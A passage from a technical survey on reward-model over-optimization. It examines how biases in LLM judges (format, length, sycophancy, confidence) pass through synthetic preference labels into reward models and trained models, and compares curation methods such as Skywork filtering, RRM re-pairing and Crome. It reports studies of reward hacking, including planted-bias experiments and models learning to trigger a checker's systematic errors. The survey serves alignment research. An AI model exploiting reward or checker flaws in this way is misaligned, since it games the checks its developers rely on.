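| Labels (M) | Height, harmless noise | Location, harmless noise | Height, harmful noise | Location, harmful noise |
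|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 18.0 nats | 0.40 | 0.7 nats |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 12.0 nats | 1.00 | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 10.8 nats | 1.43 | 5.5 nats |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 10.1 nats | 1.92 | 9.3 nats |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 10.0 nats | 2.00 | 10.0 nats |

With harmful noise, more labels raise the peak, delay it and improve the gold reward at every KL budget. The benefit shrinks as the judge's errors come to cause most of the damage. At 4,000 labels, chance and the judge's errors do equal damage, and the peak is half as high as it would be with unlimited labels. Going from 100,000 labels to an unlimited number raises the peak by only 4 per cent.

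The two cases differ only in whether they assume that the features a reward model misjudges by chance do harm when optimization pushes them to extremes. If they reduce the gold reward by h·n²/2 instead of n²/2, more labels move the peak earlier only when h is below b²/(2 + 2b² + e²). That threshold is 0.07 at M = 1,000 and 0.1 with unlimited labels, so chance errors would have to be less than about a tenth as harmful as the artefact.

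The experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that chance errors do harm. Their judge was right by definition (b = 0), so if chance errors were harmless, the gold reward would never have started to fall. It did fall, but less with more data. The small size of their proxies may have caused some of the decline, but that would not explain why more data reduced it.

More labels could also do damage by raising b, which the toy model holds fixed, because a reward model with little data may not have learned the artefact yet. If extra labels raised b from 0.25 to 0.5, the peak's limiting height would fall from 8 to 2. The damage therefore depends on how large judges' biases are and how many labels a reward model needs to learn them.

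A judge can also have many small biases. If several artefacts are independent and each is harmful in the same way, the sum of their squared weights replaces b², so four artefacts with a weight of 0.25 each lower the peak as much as one with a weight of 0.5. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated artefacts. According to its full title, removing one of them redirects the optimization pressure.

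### How biased judges are

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgement bias, in which an irrelevant feature sways the verdict, from judgement error, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to spot a mistake. Its benchmark covers twelve types of bias, including length, confident tone and apparent majority support, and counts a changed verdict as bias only if the judge chose correctly without the irrelevant feature. The distinction matters less for preference data, because a judge that doesn't know a fact will mislabel every pair that depends on it, so those errors, like those from bias, do not cancel out.

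*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines a judge's bias on a group of pairs, such as those in which one answer is longer. The bias is the average gap between the judge's confidence in an answer and how often people prefer it, among pairs with similar confidence. Using more pairs makes the estimate of this gap more precise but does not move the gap towards zero.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured judges' format biases. For each format, such as bold text, they asked judges to choose between a response that used it and a copy with it removed, using 200 such pairs. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text in 89.5 per cent of pairs, links in 87 per cent and lists in 76 per cent.

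A reward model that matched the judge's 89.5 per cent preference for bold text would score the bold version 2.1 points higher, from log(0.895/0.105). That probably overstates the effect of bold text on ordinary pairs. The two versions in this test have the same content, so even a judge that used formatting only to break ties would pick the bold version nearly 100 per cent of the time.

Formatting can also make a response easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models' preferences with people's. The researchers rewrote responses to increase one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice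 with the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges.

Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time. The reward models disagreed more than 50 per cent of the time on vagueness and jargon but about 15 per cent of the time on list structure, because people liked lists too. The prompted judges chose the more sycophantic response roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

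Judges do worst on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the easy part, the median judge reached 89 per cent. Optimization against a proxy tends to produce responses that look better than they are, so accuracy on adversarial pairs may be the better guide to a judge's effect near the peak.

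The same experiment illustrates the argument about removing noise on a small scale. Judges also have a position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. This raised average agreement with people across eight benchmarks from 57.7 to 62.5 per cent, with gains on most of them. On adversarial LLMBar, however, agreement fell from 48.3 to 45.6 per cent, because the position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers, which favoured the wrong answers there.

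These judges' internal activations often contained the information needed to pick the right answer. A small classifier that read them agreed with the human labels on 84.6 per cent of the adversarial pairs. Much of that agreement came from surface features, since the shorter answer is usually right on this benchmark, but the classifier still reached 68.6 per cent after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine such features. Collecting more of the same verdicts would not recover this information; the classifier has to be trained on human labels.

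A developer can also introduce a bias through the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that accepted or rejected single answers after seeing a few worked examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted about 82 per cent of answers on two datasets, 20 to 30 percentage points more than people did. An equally strong skew towards rejection had almost no effect. A pipeline normally uses the same prompt for every label, so this kind of error affects the whole dataset. General leniency matters less when a judge compares two responses, because it raises the judge's ratings of both.

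### How the bias reaches trained models

A reward model can pick up a bias even when the judge is instructed to avoid it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled pairs of responses according to a constitution, a written set of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that scores responses as a weighted sum of graded behaviours, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. Forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours can prevent this, but only for behaviours that someone has thought to list.

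A reward model can learn a format bias from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples containing bold text or lists from a set of preference data, then added a few pairs in which the chosen response used one of these formats and the rejected one did not. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs that differed only in format.

| Share of planted pairs | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
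|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The unfiltered base set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14 per cent is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and using ten times as many raised it by only 8 more. The planted pairs were unusually clear, since the format always won and little else differed. A real judge's bias is mixed with differences in quality and may take longer to learn. Still, a few hundred clear examples are a tiny fraction of a typical synthetic dataset. If reward models pick up a judge's format biases this early, b nears its full value long before the dataset reaches 100,000 pairs, and further labels mainly reduce random error.

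Reward models may even exaggerate the biases in their data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four of their reward models. When only one response in a pair used jargon, that response was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. When only one used list structure, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. In the limit derived above, the reward model reproduces the preferences in its labels, so this gap suggests something more than exact copying. One possible explanation is that a model can recognize features such as jargon or length more easily than quality and relies on them too heavily. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a feature stands out more in the rewritten pairs than in ordinary ones.

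Optimization then passes the bias to the language model. Zhang and colleagues first tried best-of-N using a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists. As N grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. They then used DPO and, separately, PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had rarely used bold text. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers and adjusts for length.

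| Model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| DPO, three rounds with new responses | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

The win rates rose along with the formatting, so the last column shows no sign of over-optimization. But GPT-4's own ratings are biased towards bold text and lists, so it is a poor gold measure for this bias. Results were mixed on a test of school mathematics, where formatting earns no credit. Accuracy went from 76.9 per cent before training to 80.5 after three rounds of DPO and 73.6 after PPO. The experiment shows that a planted bias passes to the trained model, but not that it lowers true quality.

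*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that training can transfer a judge's preferences even when no one deliberately plants them. The study trained two students from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5. Both judges then compared the students' responses. The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. It was 23.6 per cent when the students learned to imitate responses written by the judges, but only 5.2 per cent when they learned by DPO from the judges' preference labels. For example, the score would be 5.2 per cent if each student won 52.6 per cent of comparisons under its own judge and 47.4 per cent under the other.

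At least with these two judges, labels alone therefore transferred the judge's preferences much less than text the judge had written. Style and format accounted for a large part of the leakage in the imitation experiments. In a repeat of the test with a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score for this pair of judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the students' responses to neutralize their style.

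Leakage can also make over-optimization harder to detect. If the same judge, or a closely related model, both labels the data and grades the trained model, the grades will rise as the trained model learns the judge's preferences. True quality can then start to fall without any drop in the measured score.

### Whether more labels make the bias worse

None of this shows that adding labels makes matters worse. A judge can be just as biased, and pass just as much bias to the trained model, with 10,000 labels as with a million. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of synthetic data, but they replaced other data to keep the training set at 30,000 examples, so they changed the mixture rather than the amount. Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs also changed the mixture, making the labels more biased on average. To show that more labels accelerate over-optimization, an experiment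 would have to keep the judge's bias fixed and change only the number of labels.

The closest test comes from Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs. The biased reward model labelled 20,000 pairs for the first round of the three-round run and 60,000 pairs for the single-round run. The models trained on these two sets had similar levels of format bias. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, past some threshold, more training data does not necessarily lead to more bias. This fits the planted-pair experiment, in which most of the preference for lists came from the smallest dose. However, the comparison is weak evidence about the peak because it covers only two dataset sizes and measures formatting instead of quality.

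One of their comparison models provides evidence against this. Earlier researchers had trained it from the same starting model, using several rounds of DPO against a reward model that had no planted bias and was trained on much more preference data. It used bold text in 41.5 per cent of its responses, compared with 26.9 per cent for the model trained on the planted bias. But the larger dataset came from many sources with their own format biases, so its composition may explain the difference.

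Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a small set of human-labelled pairs, about 3,900 by their description of the split, and then added labels from a biased judge for the remaining 74,000 or so. The judges were smaller reward models, and at least one disagreed with people mainly over length and formatting. With human labels alone, the trained models were 66 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. Adding labels from a judge that agreed with people 82 per cent of the time raised accuracy to 71 per cent, and a judge with 74 per cent agreement raised it to 68. A judge with 66 per cent agreement lowered it to 64, and an untrained one, which agreed with people half the time, lowered it to 55.

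In this experiment, adding many judge labels helped when the judge was more accurate than a reward model trained on human labels alone. It hurt when the judge was no better than that model, and hurt severely when the judge was much worse. We would expect this pattern if more labels pull the reward model towards the judge. Judge labels that would be useful on their own can therefore do harm in a dataset that already contains better ones. Frankel and colleagues did not optimize a language model against these reward models, so we can only infer the effect on over-optimization.

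More data might weaken a reward model's reliance on artefacts. If the exaggeration that Bharadwaj and colleagues observed comes from reward models that have not yet learned to recognize quality, additional pairs could correct it. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' *WorldPM* experiments, which used labels from users' votes, reliance on length declined as the training data grew. In the toy model, a similar decline would mean that b falls as M grows, so extra labels would both raise the peak and delay it. But if the judge itself rewards length, its labels will keep favouring longer responses, and b could fall only to the level of the judge's own bias.

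## The case that the choice of pairs matters more than their number

A reward model learns an artefact from its pairs, so a developer can weaken the artefact by changing the pairs, even with the same judge. If longer answers lose as often as they win in the data, length does not predict the label. On this view, the number of pairs predicts little unless one also knows how the developer filtered them and how the two responses in each pair differ.

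In the toy model from the previous section, the gold reward peaks at 1.92 with 100,000 labels, an artefact weight b of 0.5 and harmful chance errors. Doubling the number of labels raises the peak only to 1.96. If the developer instead keeps half the labels, chosen so that b also halves, the peak rises to 6.1 and moves from 9 nats to about 80. Discarding half the labels at random leaves b unchanged and lowers the peak to 1.85, so the gain depends on whether the selection reduces the artefact's weight.

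### Equal counts, unequal results

Before building their 15-million-pair dataset, Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this view by training the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three web forums. On RewardBench, a widely used test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the StackExchange model scored 84.4 per cent, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, although the benchmark also covers chat and safety.

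*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 39 reward models, each trained on a different public preference dataset, with one trained on all the datasets together. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4. Two of the datasets contain human votes from the same chatbot-comparison site. The model trained on the one with 55,000 votes scored 62.5, and the model trained on the one with 100,000 scored 61.7.

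Pooling may be harmful because the sources contradict each other. In early experiments, which the Skywork team describes as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious features such as text format.

### What improves with scale

Even within one source, extra pairs improve some abilities and not others. With more StackExchange votes, Wang, Lin and colleagues' reward models got better at spotting planted defects but not at predicting subjective preferences. Model size also mattered on six tests with checkable answers, which covered code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. With more data, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, such as difficult science questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none.

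The same experiments suggest which pairs are most useful for training. Early in training, the reward models were already 82 per cent accurate on pairs where the chosen response was longer, but only 57 per cent accurate where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

The Bradley–Terry loss explains this pattern. Each pair pushes the chosen response's reward up relative to the rejected one's with strength 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen response's current lead. The push is 0.12 when the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 units higher, and 0.88, about seven times as strong, when it scores the chosen response 2 units lower. A reward model that has learned to reward length therefore changes little when trained on another pair in which the longer answer wins.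 Correcting this bias requires pairs in which the longer answer loses, however large the dataset is.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured the effect under optimization, using reward models from different points in training to pick the best of 256 responses (4.5 nats). With the largest reward model, scores on the benchmark Arena Hard rose until about 10 million pairs, but scores on AlpacaEval peaked at 0.6 million. Both benchmarks use a language model as the grader. Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's ask only for the best output, and AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores closely followed response length. The reward models selected shorter responses as their training data grew, so the extra pairs appeared to help on Arena Hard and hurt on AlpacaEval.

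### How the Skywork team filtered 40 million pairs

The Skywork team ran the largest test of filtering, gathering 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. A language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99 per cent of them. The team kept 26 million pairs after a two-stage process.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. Language models first wrote short notes on each pair, covering the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then labelled some of the pairs using these notes, search engines and other language models. Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort took roughly nine months.

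Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. They searched the unlabelled pool for pairs resembling those the reward model had got wrong. A wrong prediction brought in eight similar pairs, while a correct one made with 90 per cent confidence brought in only one.
3. A group of judges labelled the new pairs. The prompt for each included similar pairs with their human labels, and the team combined repeated verdicts from several models.

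The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. If a pair's existing label matched the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, the team kept the pair. If it didn't, judges labelled the pair again, with human-labelled examples in their prompts as before. A second check used another reward model, trained only on human-verified labels. To pass, a pair's label had to match the preference of this model and that of either the judges or the first reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

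Keeping the pairs whose labels match a reward model's predictions could reinforce that model's mistakes. To test for this, the team asked people to judge samples of the filtered data. People agreed with 86 per cent of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92 per cent of those they had reversed. When the team filtered with two of their older reward models, people agreed with only 71 per cent of the kept labels and 60 per cent of the reversed ones, so four in ten reversals would have introduced an error.

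### What the filtering added

The Skywork team compared several versions of the data during the first stage. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Round | Unfiltered | Filtered by models alone | Filtered with human guidance | Human guidance, with wrong labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

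The team tested the second stage on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than training on the starting data alone. Adding curated pairs kept improving the score, with the largest gains in this stage. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only 1.8 per cent of the early version, about 290,000 pairs, outscored the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

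A separate experiment on the first round measured each part of the process individually. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Human curation added 2.3 points, and putting retrieved human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt added 0.9.

Filtering with a judge removes only the errors that the judge doesn't share. Suppose 75 per cent of the labels are right, and a judge that is also right 75 per cent of the time checks them. If the two make mistakes independently, 90 per cent of the labels they agree on are right. If they make the same mistakes, the judge approves every label and accuracy stays at 75 per cent. Language models had produced much of the original labelling, so a filter made of similar models may have shared most of their mistakes. The Skywork team also mention their judges' limited ability as a possible reason for the small gain.

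Human curation did not guarantee a large improvement either. It added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they had the written notes on each pair, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and language models.

The number of pairs still matters. Reversing wrong labels instead of discarding the pairs both corrected the data and enlarged it, and the score rose. In the final models, adding reversed pairs from the 14 million discarded ones to the 26 million curated ones raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. More data helped when it was curated, but the filtering determined whether adding data helped at all.

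The WorldPM results also limit how far the finding extends. Detection of defects kept improving as WorldPM scaled to 15 million StackExchange votes, which had no comparable curation. The 12 million uncurated pairs may have failed only because they were a mostly synthetic mixture from many sources, or because the average score included subjective preferences.

### From benchmark scores to the peak

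All these scores measure how often a reward model ranks two existing responses correctly. They do not trace an over-optimization curve, so, like the results on planted defects, they are only indirect evidence about the peak. The Skywork team found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve its results on other benchmarks.

Some of their tests, such as RM-Bench, come closer to the question. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model still prefers the correct answer when the two answers differ in style. In the easy condition the correct answer has the richer style, and in the hard condition the wrong answer does.

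| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best open model, 70 billion parameters | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Skywork V2, based on Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, based on Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, based on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The best of these models is far less sensitive to style than its predecessor. But all three Skywork models in the table trained on the same 26 million pairs, and the smallest scores barely above chance when style favours the wrong answer. Good pairs reduced reliance on style only in models that could recognize the correct answer by other means.

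In a test of picking the best response from a set of candidates, the Llama-based model was right 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 for GPT-4o and 58.7 for the team's previous model of the same size. The team also ran best-of-N on five tasks with checkable answers, where the gold measure is correctness, so the results form an over-optimization curve. Accuracy kept rising with N for every new model on every task, except for one small model on the science questions. In those other cases, any peak lies beyond the range tested. But the team did not plot a curve for the same model trained on unfiltered pairs, so the experiment cannot show how much of this resilience comes from the filtering.

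They then used the reward models for reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter language model averaged 33.2 on four benchmarks before training. Training against an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training against the new Llama-based one raised it to 40.9. The drop under the older model looks like over-optimization, and the better data may have prevented it. With a different language model, though, both reward models raised the average, from 40.0 to 45.9 with the older one and to 52.3 with the new one. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show when performance peaked.

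### Re-pairing responses across prompts

Developers can also construct pairs in which an artefact no longer predicts the label, rather than only filtering the pairs they already have. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining responses with prompts they did not answer. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question can teach a reward model not to reward length and formatting alone.

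For each prompt they drew two other examples at random from the dataset. Together the three examples contain six responses, of which two answer the prompt and four do not. Six responses form 15 pairs, and simple rules supply the labels:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In the eight pairs that set a response to the prompt against one from elsewhere, the response to the prompt wins.
- In the six pairs of responses from elsewhere, the label is a tie.

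Suppose a tenth of the chosen responses begin with a stock phrase and none of the rejected ones do. In the original data, whenever only one response has the phrase, it wins. In the eight mixed pairs it wins as often as it loses, because a response with the phrase is as likely to come from another prompt as from this one. If each tie counts as half a win, the phrase wins about 53 per cent of the time over all 15 pairs. A reward model that used only the phrase would give it a reward of 0.14, compared with an unlimited reward under the original labels. The calculation works for any feature of a response that doesn't depend on the prompt, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

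Liu, Xiong and colleagues used 700,000 preference pairs to create 14 times as many new ones, but most of these were too easy to be useful. They scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs. The chosen response was longer than the rejected one in about 60 per cent of the original pairs, and the new set was more balanced in length.

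They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and optimized against both models. The DPO runs used on-policy responses that the reward models had labelled. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of characters per response in brackets.

| Optimization | Ordinary reward model | Trained with re-paired data |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% (3,072) | 47.7% (1,770) |
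| Best of 64 | 40.5% (2,992) | 62.8% (1,770) |
| DPO | 33.5% (2,416) | 52.5% (1,723) |

Moving from 8 to 64 samples raises the divergence from 1.2 to 3.2 nats. This extra optimization added 4 points with the ordinary reward model and 15 with the robust one, as one would expect if re-pairing delays over-optimization. Without the length adjustment, the gains are closer, at 7 and 10 points. Scores did not start to fall with either reward model in this range. GPT-4 served as the gold measure, so its biases other than length remain in the scores.

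In another test, Liu, Xiong and colleagues planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. They then added the phrase at random to best-of-N candidates. The robust reward model selected candidates with the phrase less often than the ordinary one. A similar test with an emoji gave the same result.

The robust model also had more than three times as many training pairs, and the experiment did not include a model trained on 2.4 million ordinary pairs. But the extra pairs contained no new responses and required no new verdicts from a judge, so the improvement came from new contrasts between existing texts.

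Ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO model's win rate was 51.7 per cent instead of 52.5, and its score on another benchmark was slightly higher.

Re-pairing lowered accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent, although the overall average rose from 80.6 to 84.2. The method also treats some real qualities as artefacts because they do not depend on the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues describe a pair in which one response is safe and the other unsafe, but both come from other prompts. The method labels this pair a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore the difference in safety. They suggest removing such pairs with a separate safety model.

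### Editing one quality at a time

Re-paired responses usually differ in topic, which is an easy difference to learn. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) built finer contrasts with Crome, a method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They asked a language model to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrote an answer to make it better or worse on one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. Improved versions are labeled as better than the original, and degraded versions as worse.

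An edit can still change an artefact along with the quality. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their rewards, each tie adds the loss

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ = 0. Length then earns nothing when neither answer is relevant. As in the re-pairing method, a filter keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

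Rewriting introduces its own artefact, because the edited text carries the editing model's style. Improvements put that style in the chosen response and degradations put it in the rejected one, so its effect should roughly cancel if the dataset has similar numbers of both. This balance does not correct the editing model's errors about quality. If the model treats a false claim as true, its corrections will teach the reward model to prefer that claim.

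Srivastava and colleagues compared a 9-billion-parameter Crome model with an ordinary reward model and one trained by re-pairing. In the version that compares two responses directly, Crome scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, against 82.5 for re-pairing and 81.2 for the ordinary model. In the Bradley–Terry version, Crome still led on average but scored lower than re-pairing on the hardest chat questions, with 65.8 per cent against 69.2. Crome also lost less accuracy than re-pairing when paraphrases, irrelevant text or odd punctuation altered the inputs, and it did better on 21 of 23 such changes. A version of Crome that used a weaker editing model kept most of this advantage, doing better on 18 of the 23.

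They then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling on 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the selected responses. The last column below excludes ties.

| N | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

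Crome's lead grows from 14 to 23 points because there are fewer ties, probably because the two models pick the same response less often when they have more to choose from. Its share of the decided comparisons barely changes, so the growing lead is little evidence that the ordinary model deteriorates as optimization increases. The results against the re-pairing method follow the same pattern. Up to N = 32, or 2.5 nats, these comparisons show that Crome is a better reward model but show no difference in how soon over-optimization begins.

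A safety test offers some evidence of such a difference. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the selected response complied with a harmful request. Crome's selections complied less often than those of the other two reward models, and the gap widened as N grew. On school mathematics, where answers can be checked, Crome had a consistent lead across values of N.

### Artefacts that nobody listed

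Correcting artefacts one at a time requires knowing what they are. Wang, Tian and colleagues call the practice unsustainable and compare it to whack-a-mole. The main attraction of re-pairing and Crome is that neither needs a list of artefacts, but both leave gaps.

Re-pairing responses with other prompts removes the reward only for features that belong to the response alone. Sycophancy depends on the prompt, since a response can agree with a user's opinion only if the user has stated one. The same response is no longer sycophantic when it is moved to another prompt. The added pairs therefore contain no example of a sycophantic answer being rejected in favor of a better one, so any reward the original labels give to sycophancy remains.

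A reward model can also satisfy the added labels while keeping an ordinary artefact. For example, it could give every irrelevant response a score of zero and every relevant one a high score plus a bonus for any bold text. This would fit all the added labels, because relevant responses beat irrelevant ones and irrelevant ones tie. The bonus would still decide between two relevant responses, which is the choice that matters in optimization. Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that their data removes the artefact's influence, but it relies on the added pairs and does not rule out this behaviour. The much shorter responses in their experiments suggest that real reward models do not fully learn such a rule.

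Crome's edited pairs close part of this gap, because both responses answer the question. Srivastava and colleagues also derived an error bound for an idealized version with k real qualities, ℓ artefacts and m edited pairs. The part of the error that depends on the number of artefacts grows like

√(log(k + ℓ)/m)

With ten real qualities, going from 100 artefacts to 10,000 raises this term by only 40 per cent. The result assumes perfect edits, which change one quality and no artefacts, so it does not cover an edit that makes an answer both clearer and longer. Crome also relies on a list of qualities instead of a list of artefacts. If the editing model leaves out honesty about uncertainty, for example, no edited pair will teach that quality.

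*Reward Bias Substitution* shows how an unlisted feature can matter. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning against the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model, with and without a penalty for long responses. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

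Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels through 600 training steps. This is mildly favourable evidence for the curated data, since optimizing against the unmodified reward model did no visible harm on these measures. The harm came from suppressing length afterwards. The researchers attribute it to the penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models tending to favour the confident text that remains.

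They also proved that a developer cannot use any score computed on a fixed set of responses to determine whether removing a bias succeeded, moved the pressure to another artefact or went too far, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. In their proof, the same corrected reward model produces all three outcomes, depending on the starting language model. A developer has to optimize a language model against the corrected reward model and measure what changes. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to other artefacts. Liu, Xiong and colleagues did track length, a planted phrase and an emoji during optimization, but not confidence or sycophancy.

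Broader tests can find some of the remaining artefacts. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, each with a good response and one that exploits a reward model. Testing eight reward models on them exposed severe failures on particular patterns. The proposed repair removes the directions associated with selected patterns from the reward model's final layer. It needs only a small set of matched examples and no further training, but someone must first identify the patterns.

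Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arises, a method can recover the factors behind intended preferences without measuring the artefacts. A more direct approach is to search for failures. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) generated responses designed to fool a reward model and added them to its training data, which made the reward models harder to exploit and improved results in reinforcement learning. Such a search can find artefacts that no one thought to list, but it works only if some other measure can identify the responses as bad. If that measure shares the reward model's bias, the search will miss the responses that would correct it.

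## Whether labelling errors cancel out: human and AI labels compared

More labels average out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones, and how often the judge agrees with people does not show which kind it makes.

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person gets it wrong a fifth of the time, at random. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of pairs. Now suppose an AI judge is always wrong on the fifth of pairs where the worse response sounds more confident, and always right on the rest. It also agrees with a person 68 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on enough human labels ranks every kind of pair correctly, because the better response wins 80 per cent of the time on each kind. If it is trained on enough of the judge's labels instead, it learns to reward misplaced confidence, and optimization will then produce more of it.

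Random errors increase the number of labels needed. Flipping a share η of the labels at random turns a win probability p into η + (1 − 2η)p. This multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2η, but doesn't reverse the preference as long as η is below one half. Measuring the smaller distance equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when a fifth are wrong, 4 times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. A developer with cheap labels can afford the extra ones, but they won't correct the error if the wrong fifth consistently favour the confident-sounding answer.

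### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in reinforcement learning, notes that a model in training can learn to trigger a systematic error by producing the format or keyword that causes it, but cannot seek out random errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference on arithmetic. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a program that checked the answers, and corrupted the program in various ways. The program marked answers right or wrong instead of giving preference labels, so the experiment tests the general principle but doesn't directly test preference data.

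Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. A checker that systematically rejected some correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

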